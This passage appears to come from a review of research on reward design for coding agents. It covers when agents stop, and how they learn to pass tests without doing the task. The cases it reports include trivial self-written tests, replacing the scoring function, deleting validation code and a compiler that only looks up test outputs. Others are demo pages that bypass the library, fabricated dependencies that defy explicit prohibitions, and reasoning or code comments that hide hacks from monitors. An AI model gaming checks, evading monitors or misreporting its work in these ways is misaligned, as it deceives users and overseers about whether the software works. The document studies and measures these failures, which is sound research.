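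The training system affected run length in other ways too. To avoid waiting for slow runs, Yang and colleagues started 560 runs for each batch, kept the first 512 to finish and cancelled the rest. The slowest runs, about 9% of the total, therefore never influenced the model, much as under DeepSWE's rule. In another of their training campaigns, 98.3% of the attempts to summarise the agents' history failed. The agents carried on with only a fragment of it and repeated work they had already completed, which makes an agent stop late under any reward.

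### Bonuses and the last turn

Process rewards can make an agent stop even later, because a bonus for running tests can make further testing worth more than submitting, as calculated earlier. But the bonus doesn't explain why an agent would end a run without submitting, since it could collect its bonuses and still submit on the last turn.

In an invented example, an agent has up to 20 turns to complete a task, with a bonus of 0.02 for each time it runs the tests. After five turns, it has a patch with a 20% chance of passing. Patches get no reward unless the agent submits them. The table gives the expected reward for three plans, first if the agent always gets the bonus and then if it gets the bonus only in attempts that pass.

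| Plan | Bonus always paid | Bonus paid only if the run passes |
|---|---|---|
| Submit on turn 6 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Test until the limit, never submit | 0.30 | 0 |
| Test 14 times, then submit on turn 20 | 0.48 | 0.26 |

Submitting on turn 20 is the best plan in both columns, but training may not find it, because it only compares runs the model produces. If most runs either submit early or never submit, training favours never submitting when the bonus is always given (0.30 against 0.20), and the submit command becomes rarer. Once its probability has dropped to 1% per turn, only one in a hundred of the runs that reach turn 20 will submit then, so training has few examples of the reward for doing so. The model must also learn that turn 20 is different from turn 19, which is difficult unless it can see how many turns are left. SWE-Master's countdown would help with that.

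If the scoring rules count every unsubmitted run as a failure, an agent could score a pass rate of zero after such training because it stopped submitting, even if its patches are as good as before. Testing the unsubmitted patches, as Song and colleagues did, would show whether they had become worse.

Posterior-GRPO (2025), a method for rewarding the reasoning behind generated code, gives its process reward only when the outcome succeeds. In the example, this fixes the worse problem by removing any reward for never submitting, but the agent would still do slightly better to delay submission (0.26 against 0.20).

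### Partial credit and weighted steps

Another option is to use step scores without adding them to the reward. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this in the best-controlled comparison of the group, *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*. (GRPO is the group-based reinforcement learning described earlier.) Their agent, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, had to repair C and C++ programs that failed to compile. They trained it on 1,110 failures from an internal build system and evaluated it on another 400.

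The tasks had no runnable tests, and an agent can make code compile by deleting the part that caused the error. Li and colleagues therefore had a second language model, Kimi K2.5, compare each patch that compiled with the developers' own repair. A patch earned 0 if it did not compile, 0.5 if it compiled but did something different from the developers' repair, and 1 if it did the same job.

They decided against measuring how similar a patch's text is to the reference fix, which SWE-RL (2025) does in its reward, because a correct repair can look quite different. A similarity reward should also give the agent less reason to keep testing, since a test would increase the reward only if its result moved the patch closer to the text of a fix the agent has never seen.

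The agent could end a run by calling a "finish" tool, but only after at least one successful call to the compile tool. Otherwise the run ended at 50 steps, and the trainer scored the result with no penalty for reaching the limit. After an initial period of training with the layered reward, Li and colleagues trained three versions from the same checkpoint. One kept the layered reward, one replaced it with a pass/fail reward given only for correct repairs, and one kept it and added weights for individual steps.

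| Reward after the split | Correct repairs | Patches that compile | Runs the agent ended with "finish" | Runs that hit the step limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 47.5% | 84.3% | 76.4% | 4.4% |
| Layered | 48.0% | 86.3% | 79.3% | 2.7% |
| Layered, with weighted steps | 53.0% | 89.8% | 84.2% | 1.4% |

The first two columns of percentages come from the 400 evaluation tasks and the last two from the end of training. The remaining runs ended in other ways, for instance because the agent filled its context window or got stuck repeating itself.

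Of the three rewards, the pass/fail reward is the closest to a test-pass reward, and it produced the fewest voluntary stops and longer runs. It did only slightly worse than the layered reward, however. The model trained with it repaired 190 of the 400 programs, compared with 192 for the layered reward. Their rates of voluntary stopping differed by three percentage points, which could easily be chance with one training run for each reward.

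Weighting the steps had a much clearer effect. Kimi K2.5 gave each step in a compiling run a score between 0 and 1, with low scores for rereading a file and a higher starting score for running the compiler. In a run with a positive advantage, training multiplied each step's update by its score divided by the run's average score. Three steps of equal length with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 would get weights of 1.5, 1 and 0.5. In a run with a negative advantage, the order was reversed, so the least useful step got the strongest penalty. The weights changed which steps training reinforced but not the run's total reward.

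With these weights, the average length of an evaluation run fell from 23.5 steps to 17.0. Under the stopping rule, the length would not have changed, because both models earned the same reward for the same result. When an agent stops depends on how training divides credit within a run as well as on which results it rewards. The design also avoids the problem in the example above, since compiling ten more times does not raise a run's reward. Li and colleagues did not train a version with the step scores added to the reward, so their experiment does not show that adding them would have failed.

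The improvement in repairs is probably real. The weighted model solved 36 evaluation tasks that the unweighted one missed, while the reverse was true of 16. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p ≈ 0.006), though that calculation does not account for the randomness of training. Kimi K2.5 both scored the steps and judged the final repairs, so the weighted model might have learned to produce repairs that Kimi K2.5 would accept even if they were wrong. When people checked 400 of its verdicts, they agreed with 90%, and the agreement rate was almost the same for the models trained with and without weights.

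### A model that learned to finish early

Li and colleagues also tried replacing the step scores with imitation. During training, they gave one version of the model a hint about the repair and lowered the ordinary version's reward when its word probabilities differed from the hinted version's. In π-Distill, the ordinary version learned from the hinted version's runs. In OPSD (on-policy self-distillation), the ordinary version produced its own runs, and the hinted version provided the probabilities for comparison. The evaluation included no hints.

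The model trained with π-Distill called "finish" in about 98% of its training runs. In evaluation, it stopped after about 12 steps on average, compared with about 21 for a model trained on the layered reward alone. It repaired about 35% of the programs correctly, compared with 48% for the other model. Its text replacements succeeded nearly as often, at 76% compared with 81%. The main decline was in its ability to judge when a repair was complete. In this set-up, calling "finish" means that the repair is done, so the behaviour comes close to a premature victory declaration.

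The likely cause is that the model imitated the hinted runs, which contained many phrases for summing up and submitting. Li and colleagues think the ordinary model picked up this pattern without learning to complete the repair first. This could happen because a hint about how to fix the bug lets a model skip most of the investigation and reasonably stop early. A model that copies this pace without the hint will stop before it has gathered enough information.

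The imitation penalty added up over all the tokens in a run, so a shorter run could incur less of it. This can't explain on its own when the models stopped, because the OPSD penalty added up in the same way, and the model trained with it became less likely to call "finish" and more likely to hit the step limit. That model repaired only about 36% of the programs.

### Predicted and observed shifts

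Several of these results show that rewarding the outcome does not always make agents hurry. SWE-Master's early runs kept testing patches that were already correct, T1's runs grew longer during training, and the pass/fail reward for compile repairs led to slightly fewer voluntary stops than the layered reward. The table compares each result with what one would expect from the incentives alone.

| Training signal | Predicted stopping point | What happened | Strength of evidence |
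|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing for runs that hit a limit (SWE-Master, early training) | Earlier | About 20% of runs never submitted, and training collapsed | Weak: an observation during development |
| Runs that hit a limit left out of the update (DeepSWE's rule, tried on SWE-Master) | No direct pressure either way | Training collapsed, although DeepSWE's developers recommended the rule | Moderate for the collapse, weak for any shift in stopping |
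| Half pay for forced submission (SWE-Master) | Later than with no pay | Longer runs, peaking just below the limit | Moderate: the comparison tests the whole scheme |
| Pay for each passed check (T1) | Later | Turns in training roughly doubled | Weak: no comparison with other conditions held fixed |
| Added penalty on length (27-billion-parameter trials for T1) | Earlier | Runs grew past 50 turns | Weak: one brief account |
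| Pass/fail instead of layered reward (compile repairs) | Unclear | Slightly fewer voluntary stops and longer runs | Weak: small difference, one training run each |
| Weighted steps with the same reward (compile repairs) | No change | 17.0 steps instead of 23.5, with more correct repairs | Fairly strong: same starting checkpoint and reward, but one training run each |
| Imitation of hinted runs (π-Distill) | Earlier, if the model copies their pace | About 12 steps instead of 21, with fewer correct repairs | Moderate: large difference, one kind of task |

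## Training experiments on passing tests without doing the task

Reinforcement learning on tests can teach a model to pass them with code that does not work. Models learned to do this only when the scoring had a loophole, such as tests the model wrote itself or a scoring program it could alter. In the clearest experiments, the same model learned to program when it was trained without the loophole. These experiments score code, and almost none of them examine what the model tells its user, so they provide much more evidence about code that passes tests without working than about false claims that a task is done.

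### An agent that writes its own tests

In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind study, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) gave the company's Gemini 1.5 Flash model short Python problems to solve in two steps. First, the model wrote ten tests. Another language model scored them for valid inputs and correct expected outputs, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The model then wrote a solution, and its main reward was the share of its own tests that the solution passed. A separate set of good tests, which had no effect on the reward, measured whether the code worked.

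One problem asked for a function that sorts a list of numbers. After about 500 training steps, the model wrote the same test ten times, checking that the function returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 when given 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The test is valid and correct, so it scored well. But that list is already in order, and the model's function returned its input unchanged. The function passed all ten tests but would fail on any list that needed sorting. If the model had added a completion report, it could truthfully have said that all its tests passed.

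The task was not too hard, since Python has a built-in function for sorting. A small penalty on length probably led the model to pass the tests without sorting. Each character of code reduced the reward by 0.002, so the proper solution, which is eight characters longer, would have received 0.016 less. Because the tests were so weak, nothing else in the reward offset this difference. Later in training, the model went further and returned a constant value.

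The model's tests began to cover fewer cases before its code became incorrect. After 300 to 400 steps, the model correctly solved a problem about capitalising the first and last letters of every word in a text, but none of its test inputs contained more than one word.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and the rewards that come after it, so writing easy tests also got credit for the high score of the code that followed. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this with MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), which credits each step only with its own reward. In the invented example below, the judge gives full marks to both a varied set of tests and a trivial set. Full marks are worth 0.1 because the reward for writing tests had a tenth of the weight of the reward for code. The model's code passes 70% of the varied tests and all of the trivial ones.

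| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the code | Credit for writing the tests, ordinary training | Credit for writing the tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Trivial | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

With MONA, trivial tests no longer have an advantage. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times. Ordinary training reached a higher measured reward than MONA but produced worse code, which did badly on the separate tests. Both methods used the same rewards, and both models tried trivial tests during training, so the difference came from how training assigned credit.

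An agent trained with MONA cannot learn from benefits that appear only later, unless whoever scores the earlier step can foresee them. For example, an odd-looking debugging step would get no credit for making a repair possible ten turns later. The score for each step must not depend on the eventual result. In a related experiment on loan decisions, Farquhar and colleagues scored the first step by letting a frozen model finish the task, and the agent cheated again. They recommend better monitoring for current systems and see MONA as preparation for more capable ones.

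MONA also doesn't prevent single-step cheating, such as writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. The sorting example applies most directly to training where an agent's own tests count towards its reward, because an agent working towards fixed hidden tests doesn't choose the tests that determine its reward.

The set-up was also artificial because Gemini was already good at these problems. To leave room for improvement, the researchers told it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. Farquhar and colleagues think this affected learning in subtle ways. Without the prompt, ordinary training still led to cheating. MONA prevented the cheating, but the model learned nothing new.

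### A loophole the model had to find

Gemini wrote its own tests because the task required it. In another experiment, researchers left a loophole for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to discover. They trained it on 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises. Each answer ran in the same environment as the function that scored it and could replace that function. The prompt named the function but didn't say it could be replaced. An answer counted as a hack if it passed the model's own version of the function but failed the real tests.

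Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. Each training step used 256 answers, so that rate works out to about one attempt every four or five steps, which was enough for training to reinforce hacking. The model learned to hack after 80 to 100 steps, and by the end of training, at 200 steps, it hacked in about 79% of its answers to new problems. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but also replaced the scoring function.

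The same model, trained on the same problems without the loophole, hacked in about 0% of its answers. This is strong evidence that the loophole caused the hacking, because the two conditions differed only in the loophole and the researchers repeated the training three times. A test reward can also damage the ability it was meant to improve, because an answer that replaces the scoring function earns the full reward whether or not its solution works. In some runs, the model at first added the hack to correct solutions and later stopped producing correct solutions.

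The researchers tried to prevent this with monitors that flagged suspected hacks. They either penalised the flagged answers or excluded them from training. One monitor had access to the real test results, another was a probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity), and a third was a language model that read the answers.

| Monitor | Accuracy during training | Result with a penalty | Result with screening |
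|---|---|---|---|
| Real test results | 100% | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| Probe | About 80% with the penalty | 0% hacking | One run learned to hack |
| Language model | About 50% | Protected against hacking, but the model learned less programming | Two of three runs learned to hack |

Penalising hacks worked more reliably than screening them out of training. Screening does not discourage related behaviour, such as replacing the scoring function in an otherwise correct answer. Under screening, these replacements kept becoming more common even when the monitor caught every full hack.

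A penalty can still be too small. When the researchers made the perfect monitor wrong 10% of the time, one penalised run learned to hack, which brought the average to 15%. The rewards explain why. An answer that passed earned 3.5, including 0.5 for correct formatting. An honest failure kept the 0.5 for formatting, and so did a hack that the monitor caught. If the monitor missed one hack in ten, hacking earned on average

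0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

This average reward is higher than the reward for an honest failure. Raising the penalty from 3 to 4 would have lowered the average to −0.1, but it would also have punished correct answers more heavily when the monitor flagged them by mistake. A penalty for false completion reports would involve the same trade-off, because it has to be large enough to outweigh the reward from false reports that nobody catches.

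The probe was less accurate than this 90% monitor but still prevented hacking, so accuracy alone did not decide the outcome. The probe may have detected early signs of hacking that the test results did not show. The difference may also be due to chance, since each condition had three runs.

The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, where the training prompt presents the hack as acceptable in the hope that the model won't hack under ordinary prompts. Some runs ended with little hacking, but in others the model learned the hack almost completely.

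### Rewarding the build, and tests that teach nothing

In the postcode example, the hidden tests missed a broken build. An obvious remedy is to reward the agent when the build succeeds. Zhu, Karpovich and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair*, did this with real build failures at LinkedIn. Their agent, based on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, received a reward of 1 if the build succeeded and 0 otherwise.

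After 1,000 training steps, the agent repaired 24% of the test problems, compared with 17% for the original model. It had learned to focus on upgrading dependencies (the outside packages a project uses) and rerunning the build, which suited a dataset where about 80% of the errors involved dependencies. When Zhu and colleagues extended training to 3,000 steps, the agent raised its success rate to 65% by removing validation code.

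So including the build in the reward only helps if the agent cannot weaken what the build checks. LinkedIn's full repair system uses a language model to check whether a change reduces test coverage, but Zhu and colleagues switched this check off during training and relied on manual spot checks. Their result also suggests that short experiments can miss this kind of cheating, since the agent seemed to become more skilled over the first 1,000 steps.

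Training with weak tests sometimes teaches a model almost nothing, rather than teaching it to cheat. In *Themis*, Ye, Liu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 10,000 problems from KodCode, a synthetic dataset. So many incorrect solutions passed the tests that the average reward quickly approached 1. Group-based training learns from differences in reward between attempts, and because nearly every attempt passed, the model hardly changed.

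Ye and colleagues then improved the data in stages:

| Training data | Average score on three programming benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 57.2 |
| Random KodCode problems | 56.7 |
| KodCode without easy problems and problems with too few tests | 57.7 |
| The filtered problems with stronger tests | 58.8 |

(*Themis* describes the filtered data as still worse than the baseline, although its own results put the average half a point above the original model.)

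A language model made the stronger tests by writing programs that generated inputs, including extreme cases, and known correct solutions supplied the expected outputs. On another dataset, TACO, where about 40% of the problems had five or fewer tests, the new tests caught 95.6% of a set of faulty solutions, compared with 89.3% for the original tests. Training on the new tests raised the same coding model's average from 57.9 to 59.4. The gains are modest and the exercises were short, but the results support the view that a more accurate reward produces more working code.

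### Shortcuts in repository tasks

*The Verification Horizon* studies the same problems in agents that repair whole repositories. Training reinforces faulty patches that pass the tests and discourages correct patches that fail them. To reduce both errors, the Qwen team built a judge agent that examines training tasks before the coding agent sees them. The judge can read the repository, run commands and inspect the tests. It decides whether the task description is clear enough and whether the tests check what the description asks for.

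The team compared the judge's verdicts with human labels using F1, which combines the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. The version with the most reference material scored 91% for clarity but only 81% for the match between description and tests. A mismatch can be hard to spot because the judge has to work out from the code what the tests cover.

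Poor tasks were much more common among those that an earlier Qwen model never solved, so some tasks that look too difficult are actually badly specified. A model trained on the filtered tasks improved on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro and scored about the same on SWE-bench Verified.

Even a well-written task can allow shortcuts, so the team also checked a Qwen model's runs on training tasks for seven suspicious behaviours. Overall, 60% of the runs passed.

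| Behaviour | Share of runs | Share of those runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the repository's history for the fix | 21% | 57% |
| Altering the results that tests expect | 4% | 47% |
| Interfering with the scoring program | 8% | 41% |
| Tailoring code to the visible tests | 30% | 52% |
| Writing a patch with the evaluator in mind | 9% | 56% |
| Looking for a fix outside the repository | 7% | 62% |
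| Retrieving the original solution | 4% | 72% |

Five of the seven behaviours were associated with a lower pass rate. This counts against the claim that test rewards teach every kind of shortcut, since training should make a behaviour rarer if it itself lowers the chance of passing. Retrieving the original solution was the clear exception. The low pass rates may partly reflect the team's existing precautions, such as removing later changes from the repository's history.

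Agents may take shortcuts mainly on hard tasks, which would make shortcuts that raise the pass rate look harmful when results are pooled across tasks. Suppose half of an agent's runs are on easy tasks, where it works honestly and passes 90% of the time. On hard tasks, it works honestly in half the runs and passes 10% of those, and takes a shortcut in the other half and passes 40%. Its overall pass rate is 57.5%, so the shortcut's 40% looks poor. But group-based training compares attempts at the same task, and on hard tasks the shortcut passes four times as often as honest work, so training would reinforce it. Researchers would need to compare pass rates within each task to find out which behaviours the reward reinforces.

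Results from further training suggest that the reward did favour some shortcuts. In a run without monitoring, the pass rate could keep rising while a growing share of the passes relied on shortcuts. When the team counted those passes as failures, performance fell sharply late in training.

The team then repeated the training with a monitor that checked each run's commands, network access, file edits and final patch. If a run matched a known shortcut, such as looking up the original pull request, the agent received a penalty. A reviewing agent regularly examined new runs and added any new shortcuts to the monitor's list. The table compares the two trained models. A "clean" pass is one the monitor did not flag, and the last column is the total of clean and hacked passes.

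| Benchmark | Clean passes, without → with monitor | Hacked passes, without → with monitor | All passes, without → with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% → 65.0% | 41.4% → 0.7% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% → 66.3% | 23.8% → 0.8% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.4% → 50.3% | 20.6% → 0.1% | 54.0% → 50.4% |

On average, hacked passes fell from 28.57% to 0.56% of runs, and clean passes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The total pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so anyone who looked only at the ordinary test score would have concluded that the monitor made the agent worse.

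The increase in clean passes doesn't mean that the agent became better at honest repair. Without the monitor, about 62% of runs were free of flagged shortcuts, and about 65% of those passed. With it, 99% were free of them, and about 61% passed. So the gain came from more runs being clean. (The comparison is rough, because the unmonitored agent may have worked honestly mainly on easier tasks.)

Without the monitor, an average of 76% of the flagged runs passed, compared with 65% of the others. In this trained model, shortcuts as a group were associated with more success, unlike most of the behaviours in the earlier table. This is consistent with the reward having taught the agent which shortcuts work, though the two sets of figures come from different tasks and may not cover the same behaviours.

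One weakness of the experiment is that it used the same monitor to penalise shortcuts and to identify clean passes. If the agent learned a shortcut that the monitor couldn't detect, passes that relied on it would be counted as clean. The regular reviews reduce this risk but do not remove it.

An agent can cheat to pass the tests and still deliver working code. If it copies the original fix, it has avoided the work, but the program may still run correctly, and a report of "Done" would then be true of the program. An agent that alters the tests may leave the bug in place. For work that tests can't capture, the Qwen team also tried rewards based on user feedback and on agents that evaluate the finished code.

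### From false passes to false claims

In these experiments, Gemini and Qwen3-4B had to write code but not a completion report. The closest evidence about honesty comes from other text models write, such as their reasoning before an answer.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used a language model to read another model's reasoning during training on coding tasks. They found that penalising reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat could teach the model to hide the intention while it continued to cheat. Penalising an agent whenever its completion report admits a shortcut could plausibly have the same effect.

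Reasoning can also become less informative when trainers use a faulty reward. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), models trained with such a reward hacked it in at least 59% of coding answers, compared with at most 15% for control models. A monitor that read the reasoning often missed the hacks. On coding tasks, it did better when the reasoning still included a draft of the solution that it could check than when the reasoning had shrunk to short, uninformative phrases.

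Completion reports might deteriorate in the same way, although reasoning, unlike a report, comes before the code and can affect whether it passes.

Code comments are closer to a report, since they tell a reader what the code does. In one run, Qwen3-4B learned to hack despite the probe, and the hacks that escaped detection seemed to contain more comments, some of which misdescribed the code. The researchers say this may be a way of evading the probe but needs more analysis.

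Training on tests could also affect reports indirectly, if a model that learns to cheat becomes less honest in general. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found that learning to hack rewards in the company's own training environments could lead to misaligned behaviour elsewhere, and that inoculation prompting reduced this effect. These findings make an indirect effect on completion reports more plausible.

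Researchers could use the Qwen3-4B set-up to test directly whether training with the loophole changes how often a model falsely claims success. They could ask the models trained with and without the loophole whether their solutions work, then compare how often each claims success when the real tests fail. They would need to limit the comparison to failed solutions, because a model that hacks most of the time has many more failures to misreport. They should also have both models describe the same failed solutions, to separate a change in honesty from a change in the kind of failure.

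## Benchmarks that compare passing tests with working software

Fully trained coding agents often write software that passes the tests they can see but fails in use, and the gap between test results and working software tends to grow with the size of the task. Some agents then report the work as complete. Benchmarks detect these failures by checking the software with tests and then in a second way, such as running new cases, asking maintainers to judge it, or disabling part of the code. The results can show how common a pattern is and under which conditions it appears, but seldom whether rewarding agents for passing tests caused it, because the benchmarks rarely hold the training reward constant.

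### How far test results overstate working software

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on writing 30 programs from scratch, ranging from a parser for a common data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (110,000 lines). The agents receive a specification and visible tests that each exercise one feature. Hidden tests then check the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests separately check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, while a hidden test may require all three in one query. The hidden tests add no new requirements, and the reference version passes both sets.

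The measure is the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed. One database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 percentage points. Its code handled each kind of query separately, so the grouping code could not find columns that came from a join. An everyday query could trigger this failure, even though a report that all visible tests passed would have been true.

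Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. Models with lower scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, did worse on the hidden tests and so had larger gaps between their visible and hidden results. The strongest models still had some gap, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points.

The largest gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. Zhao and colleagues also estimated that the 90th percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, rises by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in length, although length explains only about a fifth of the variation. Longer programs have more places where features must work together, but they had about as many visible tests as shorter ones, with an average of 54 for long tasks and 53 for short tasks.

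The paper calls the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad. Deliberate exploits were rare, and an agent that sincerely built each feature but failed to connect them would get the same score as one that cheated. Bad work can also go undetected, since a compiler that fails every test has a gap of zero. The gap is better read as a measure of how misleading the visible tests are.

More thorough visible tests helped only on some tasks. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on a C compiler. They suggest that better tests help when an agent can do the work but has had no signal to do it, and can widen the gap when the work is too hard for the agent.

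Human supervision did not remove the problem either. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under continuous supervision, and the compiler passed a standard collection of more than 900 test programs. On the benchmark, the compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Most of the failures came from invalid programs that it should have rejected. The standard collection never checks for this, so the tests missed a whole kind of requirement, as they did with the postcode build.

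Working longer can also widen the difference. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, agents had up to 100 steps to speed up code for graphics processors. After 10 steps, the share of tasks with a faster result in the visible test was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with a real improvement. After 100 steps, the difference was 57.8 points. An agent that keeps working as long as its visible score rises may therefore stop late and still deliver nothing useful.

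*AgentSWE* found an even larger difference when coding agents had to build other agents. The coding agents received feedback on two example cases during development, and the researchers then tested the finished agents on six new cases. Of the 50 runs that started from an empty folder, 11 ended development with at least 90 points out of 100. The agents built in those 11 runs averaged 9.9 on the new cases.

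In a review published in March 2026, METR had maintainers of open-source projects judge 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench tasks. Maintainers disagree with one another and sometimes reject good work, so METR also had them judge human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted 68% of these, and METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by that figure, so a rate of 34% would count as 50%. After this correction, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some rejections were about code quality rather than whether the code worked, and the agents had no chance to revise their patches after a review, as a human contributor would.

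### Code that serves only the tests

The most extreme case in *SpecBench* came from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on the C compiler task. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the results in a table of 2,900 lines. The program it submitted as its compiler looked up each test program in the table and produced the stored output. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

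Earlier in the same attempt, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A separate search program, which prompts the agent for new versions and keeps the most promising, chose the table for its higher score on the visible tests. The model produced the exploit, but a rule outside the model made it the final result. Reinforcement learning selects by score in a similar way, though a reward based on the hidden tests would have been zero for this table.

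*AgentSWE* reports a smaller case of the same trick. A Qwen model had to build an agent that answers questions about databases, and wrote a 2,073-line script that recognised phrases from the two example cases and ran prewritten queries for them. The script scored 96 on the examples at the end of development. On the new cases, five of the six runs stopped at once with the message "Unknown case type: None", and the sixth failed because it looked for a table that did not exist.

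*Building to the Test*, by researchers at Microsoft, examines how access to the scoring tests changes what an agent delivers. The task was to rebuild a data table written in React, a framework for web pages, as a reusable library in Angular, another such framework. The scoring used 222 browser tests that click, drag and type. Such tests can't operate a library directly, so they run on a demonstration page that is supposed to use it. The researchers tried three conditions:

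- In c0, the agent had no access to the tests and decided for itself when the work was complete.
- In c3, it could run the tests and see their names and results, but not their code. Its instructions described them as a development aid and not the goal.
- In c9, it had the same access, but without that warning and with less guidance on how to work.

The conditions differed in more than access. The agents in c3 and c9 also received a working demonstration of the React original, and c9 changed several parts of the instructions at once, so comparing c0 with the other two is more informative than comparing c3 with c9. Every condition asked for reusable components and ruled out a single large demonstration.

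The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 three times in each condition. For four parts of the table (row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation), they then checked whether the demonstration used the library or contained its own copy of the code. Each cell below lists the three runs in order.

| Condition | Claude: tests passed | Claude: parts bypassing the library | GPT-5.5: tests passed | GPT-5.5: parts bypassing the library |
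|---|---|---|---|---|
| c0 | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| c3 | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| c9 | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Without the tests, the agents built real libraries that lacked between 33 and 74 of the required behaviours. They delivered no demonstration pages, so the researchers wrote some to score the libraries. The agents had checked their work with small unit tests that didn't operate the table as a user would. In one run, Claude considered testing in a browser but decided that its unit tests were enough.

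With the tests, 7 of the 12 runs bypassed the library in at least one part. In 12 of the 20 bypassed parts, the library contained code that appeared to work, but the demonstration never called it. In the other 8, the library had no code that did the job.

To confirm that the library code was unused, the researchers replaced the relevant function with one that does nothing and reran the tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests passed before and after the change, so the demonstration must have been using its own copy of the function. The same change to a Claude library that the demonstration did use reduced the passes from 29 to 17. Disabling any of the 12 unused parts left the number of passes unchanged, while disabling any of the three parts chosen for comparison reduced it. This is strong evidence about which code ran, but it does not explain why the agents wrote it that way.

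Access to the tests also helped. Four Claude runs passed all 222 tests and kept the library in use, a clearly better result than any run without access. Claude worked for 65 to 221 minutes with the tests and 17 to 27 minutes without them. An outside check can therefore keep an agent working longer and improve its work, but it can also lead the agent to aim for passing the check instead of fulfilling the request. None of the twelve runs with access included unit tests written by the agent.

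One GPT-5.5 run had access to the tests but never ran them. It stopped after about nine minutes with a real library that passed 161 of the tests, much like the runs in c0. This suggests that using the tests, not just having access to them, made the difference, but it is only one run.

### When the software cannot be set up

The agents built in *AgentSWE* produced nothing that could be graded in 157 of 270 traced runs on new cases, almost always because the program exited with an error or ran out of time. Nearly half of those 157 runs crashed within one second. Some tried to install packages into a folder where the rules forbade it. A language model that read only the source code gave similar scores to agents that achieved nothing and agents that achieved something. Excluding one weak builder, the averages were 44.2 and 45.8 points.

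An agent can also hide a setup failure. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) tested agents whose job is to install a project's dependencies and get its tests to run. Each of four small projects needed a package that the agent could not obtain, such as one on a company's private server, so the tests could pass only if the agent wrote a stand-in for the package or changed the tests.

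The main experiments used SetupX, an existing setup agent, with the model Qwen3.5-Plus. In all 16 runs without a prohibition, the agent made the tests pass by fabricating the package. Matter then added two sentences to the prompt that forbade stand-ins and told the agent to report that the environment could not be set up. The agent still fabricated the package in 15 of 24 runs, a decrease that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005).

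The same two sentences had less effect when they were in the project's documentation. There, 21 of 24 runs ended with a fabricated package, compared with all 24 when the documentation contained neutral text. Many agents never opened the file. In a further experiment, Matter showed the agent the file at the start, and 9 of 12 runs still ended with a fabricated package. All 12 did in that experiment's other condition, which had the rule in the prompt.

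The agents' notes show that some had read and understood the prohibition. One mentioned it twice, tried again to reach the package server, and then decided to write the package itself. It explained, "This is the expected environment setup, not a test workaround."

Calling every stand-in a fabrication is debatable when stand-ins weren't forbidden, because programmers often replace an unavailable service with a simple imitation while testing. The runs that broke an explicit rule are better evidence of a problem. The classification also depends only on whether the tests pass at the end, so an agent that wrote a stand-in and told the user about it would still count as cheating.

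Matter next built a simpler agent and tried other safeguards with two models. The table shows how many of the 16 runs in each condition ended with passing tests. On these projects, a passing result means the agent fabricated a package or altered the tests.

| Safeguard | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| The tool and a general policy against reward hacking | 16 | 5 |
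| The tool and the policy, with a rule that names stand-ins | 2 | 0 |
| A direct prohibition in the prompt | 3 | 0 |
| The prohibition and the tool, with the run ending after a report | 0 | 0 |

Giving the models a way to report problems had no effect by itself, and neither model used it. A general policy helped only one model. The large improvements came when the rules named the forbidden behaviour.

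The fifth row also concerns stopping. With the direct prohibition, Qwen fabricated in three of 16 runs, and the other 13 continued to the 60-step limit instead of ending with an honest report. When the agent had a reporting tool that ended the run, it reported failure in 15 of 16 runs. An agent forbidden to fake success apparently also needs an accepted way to stop without succeeding.

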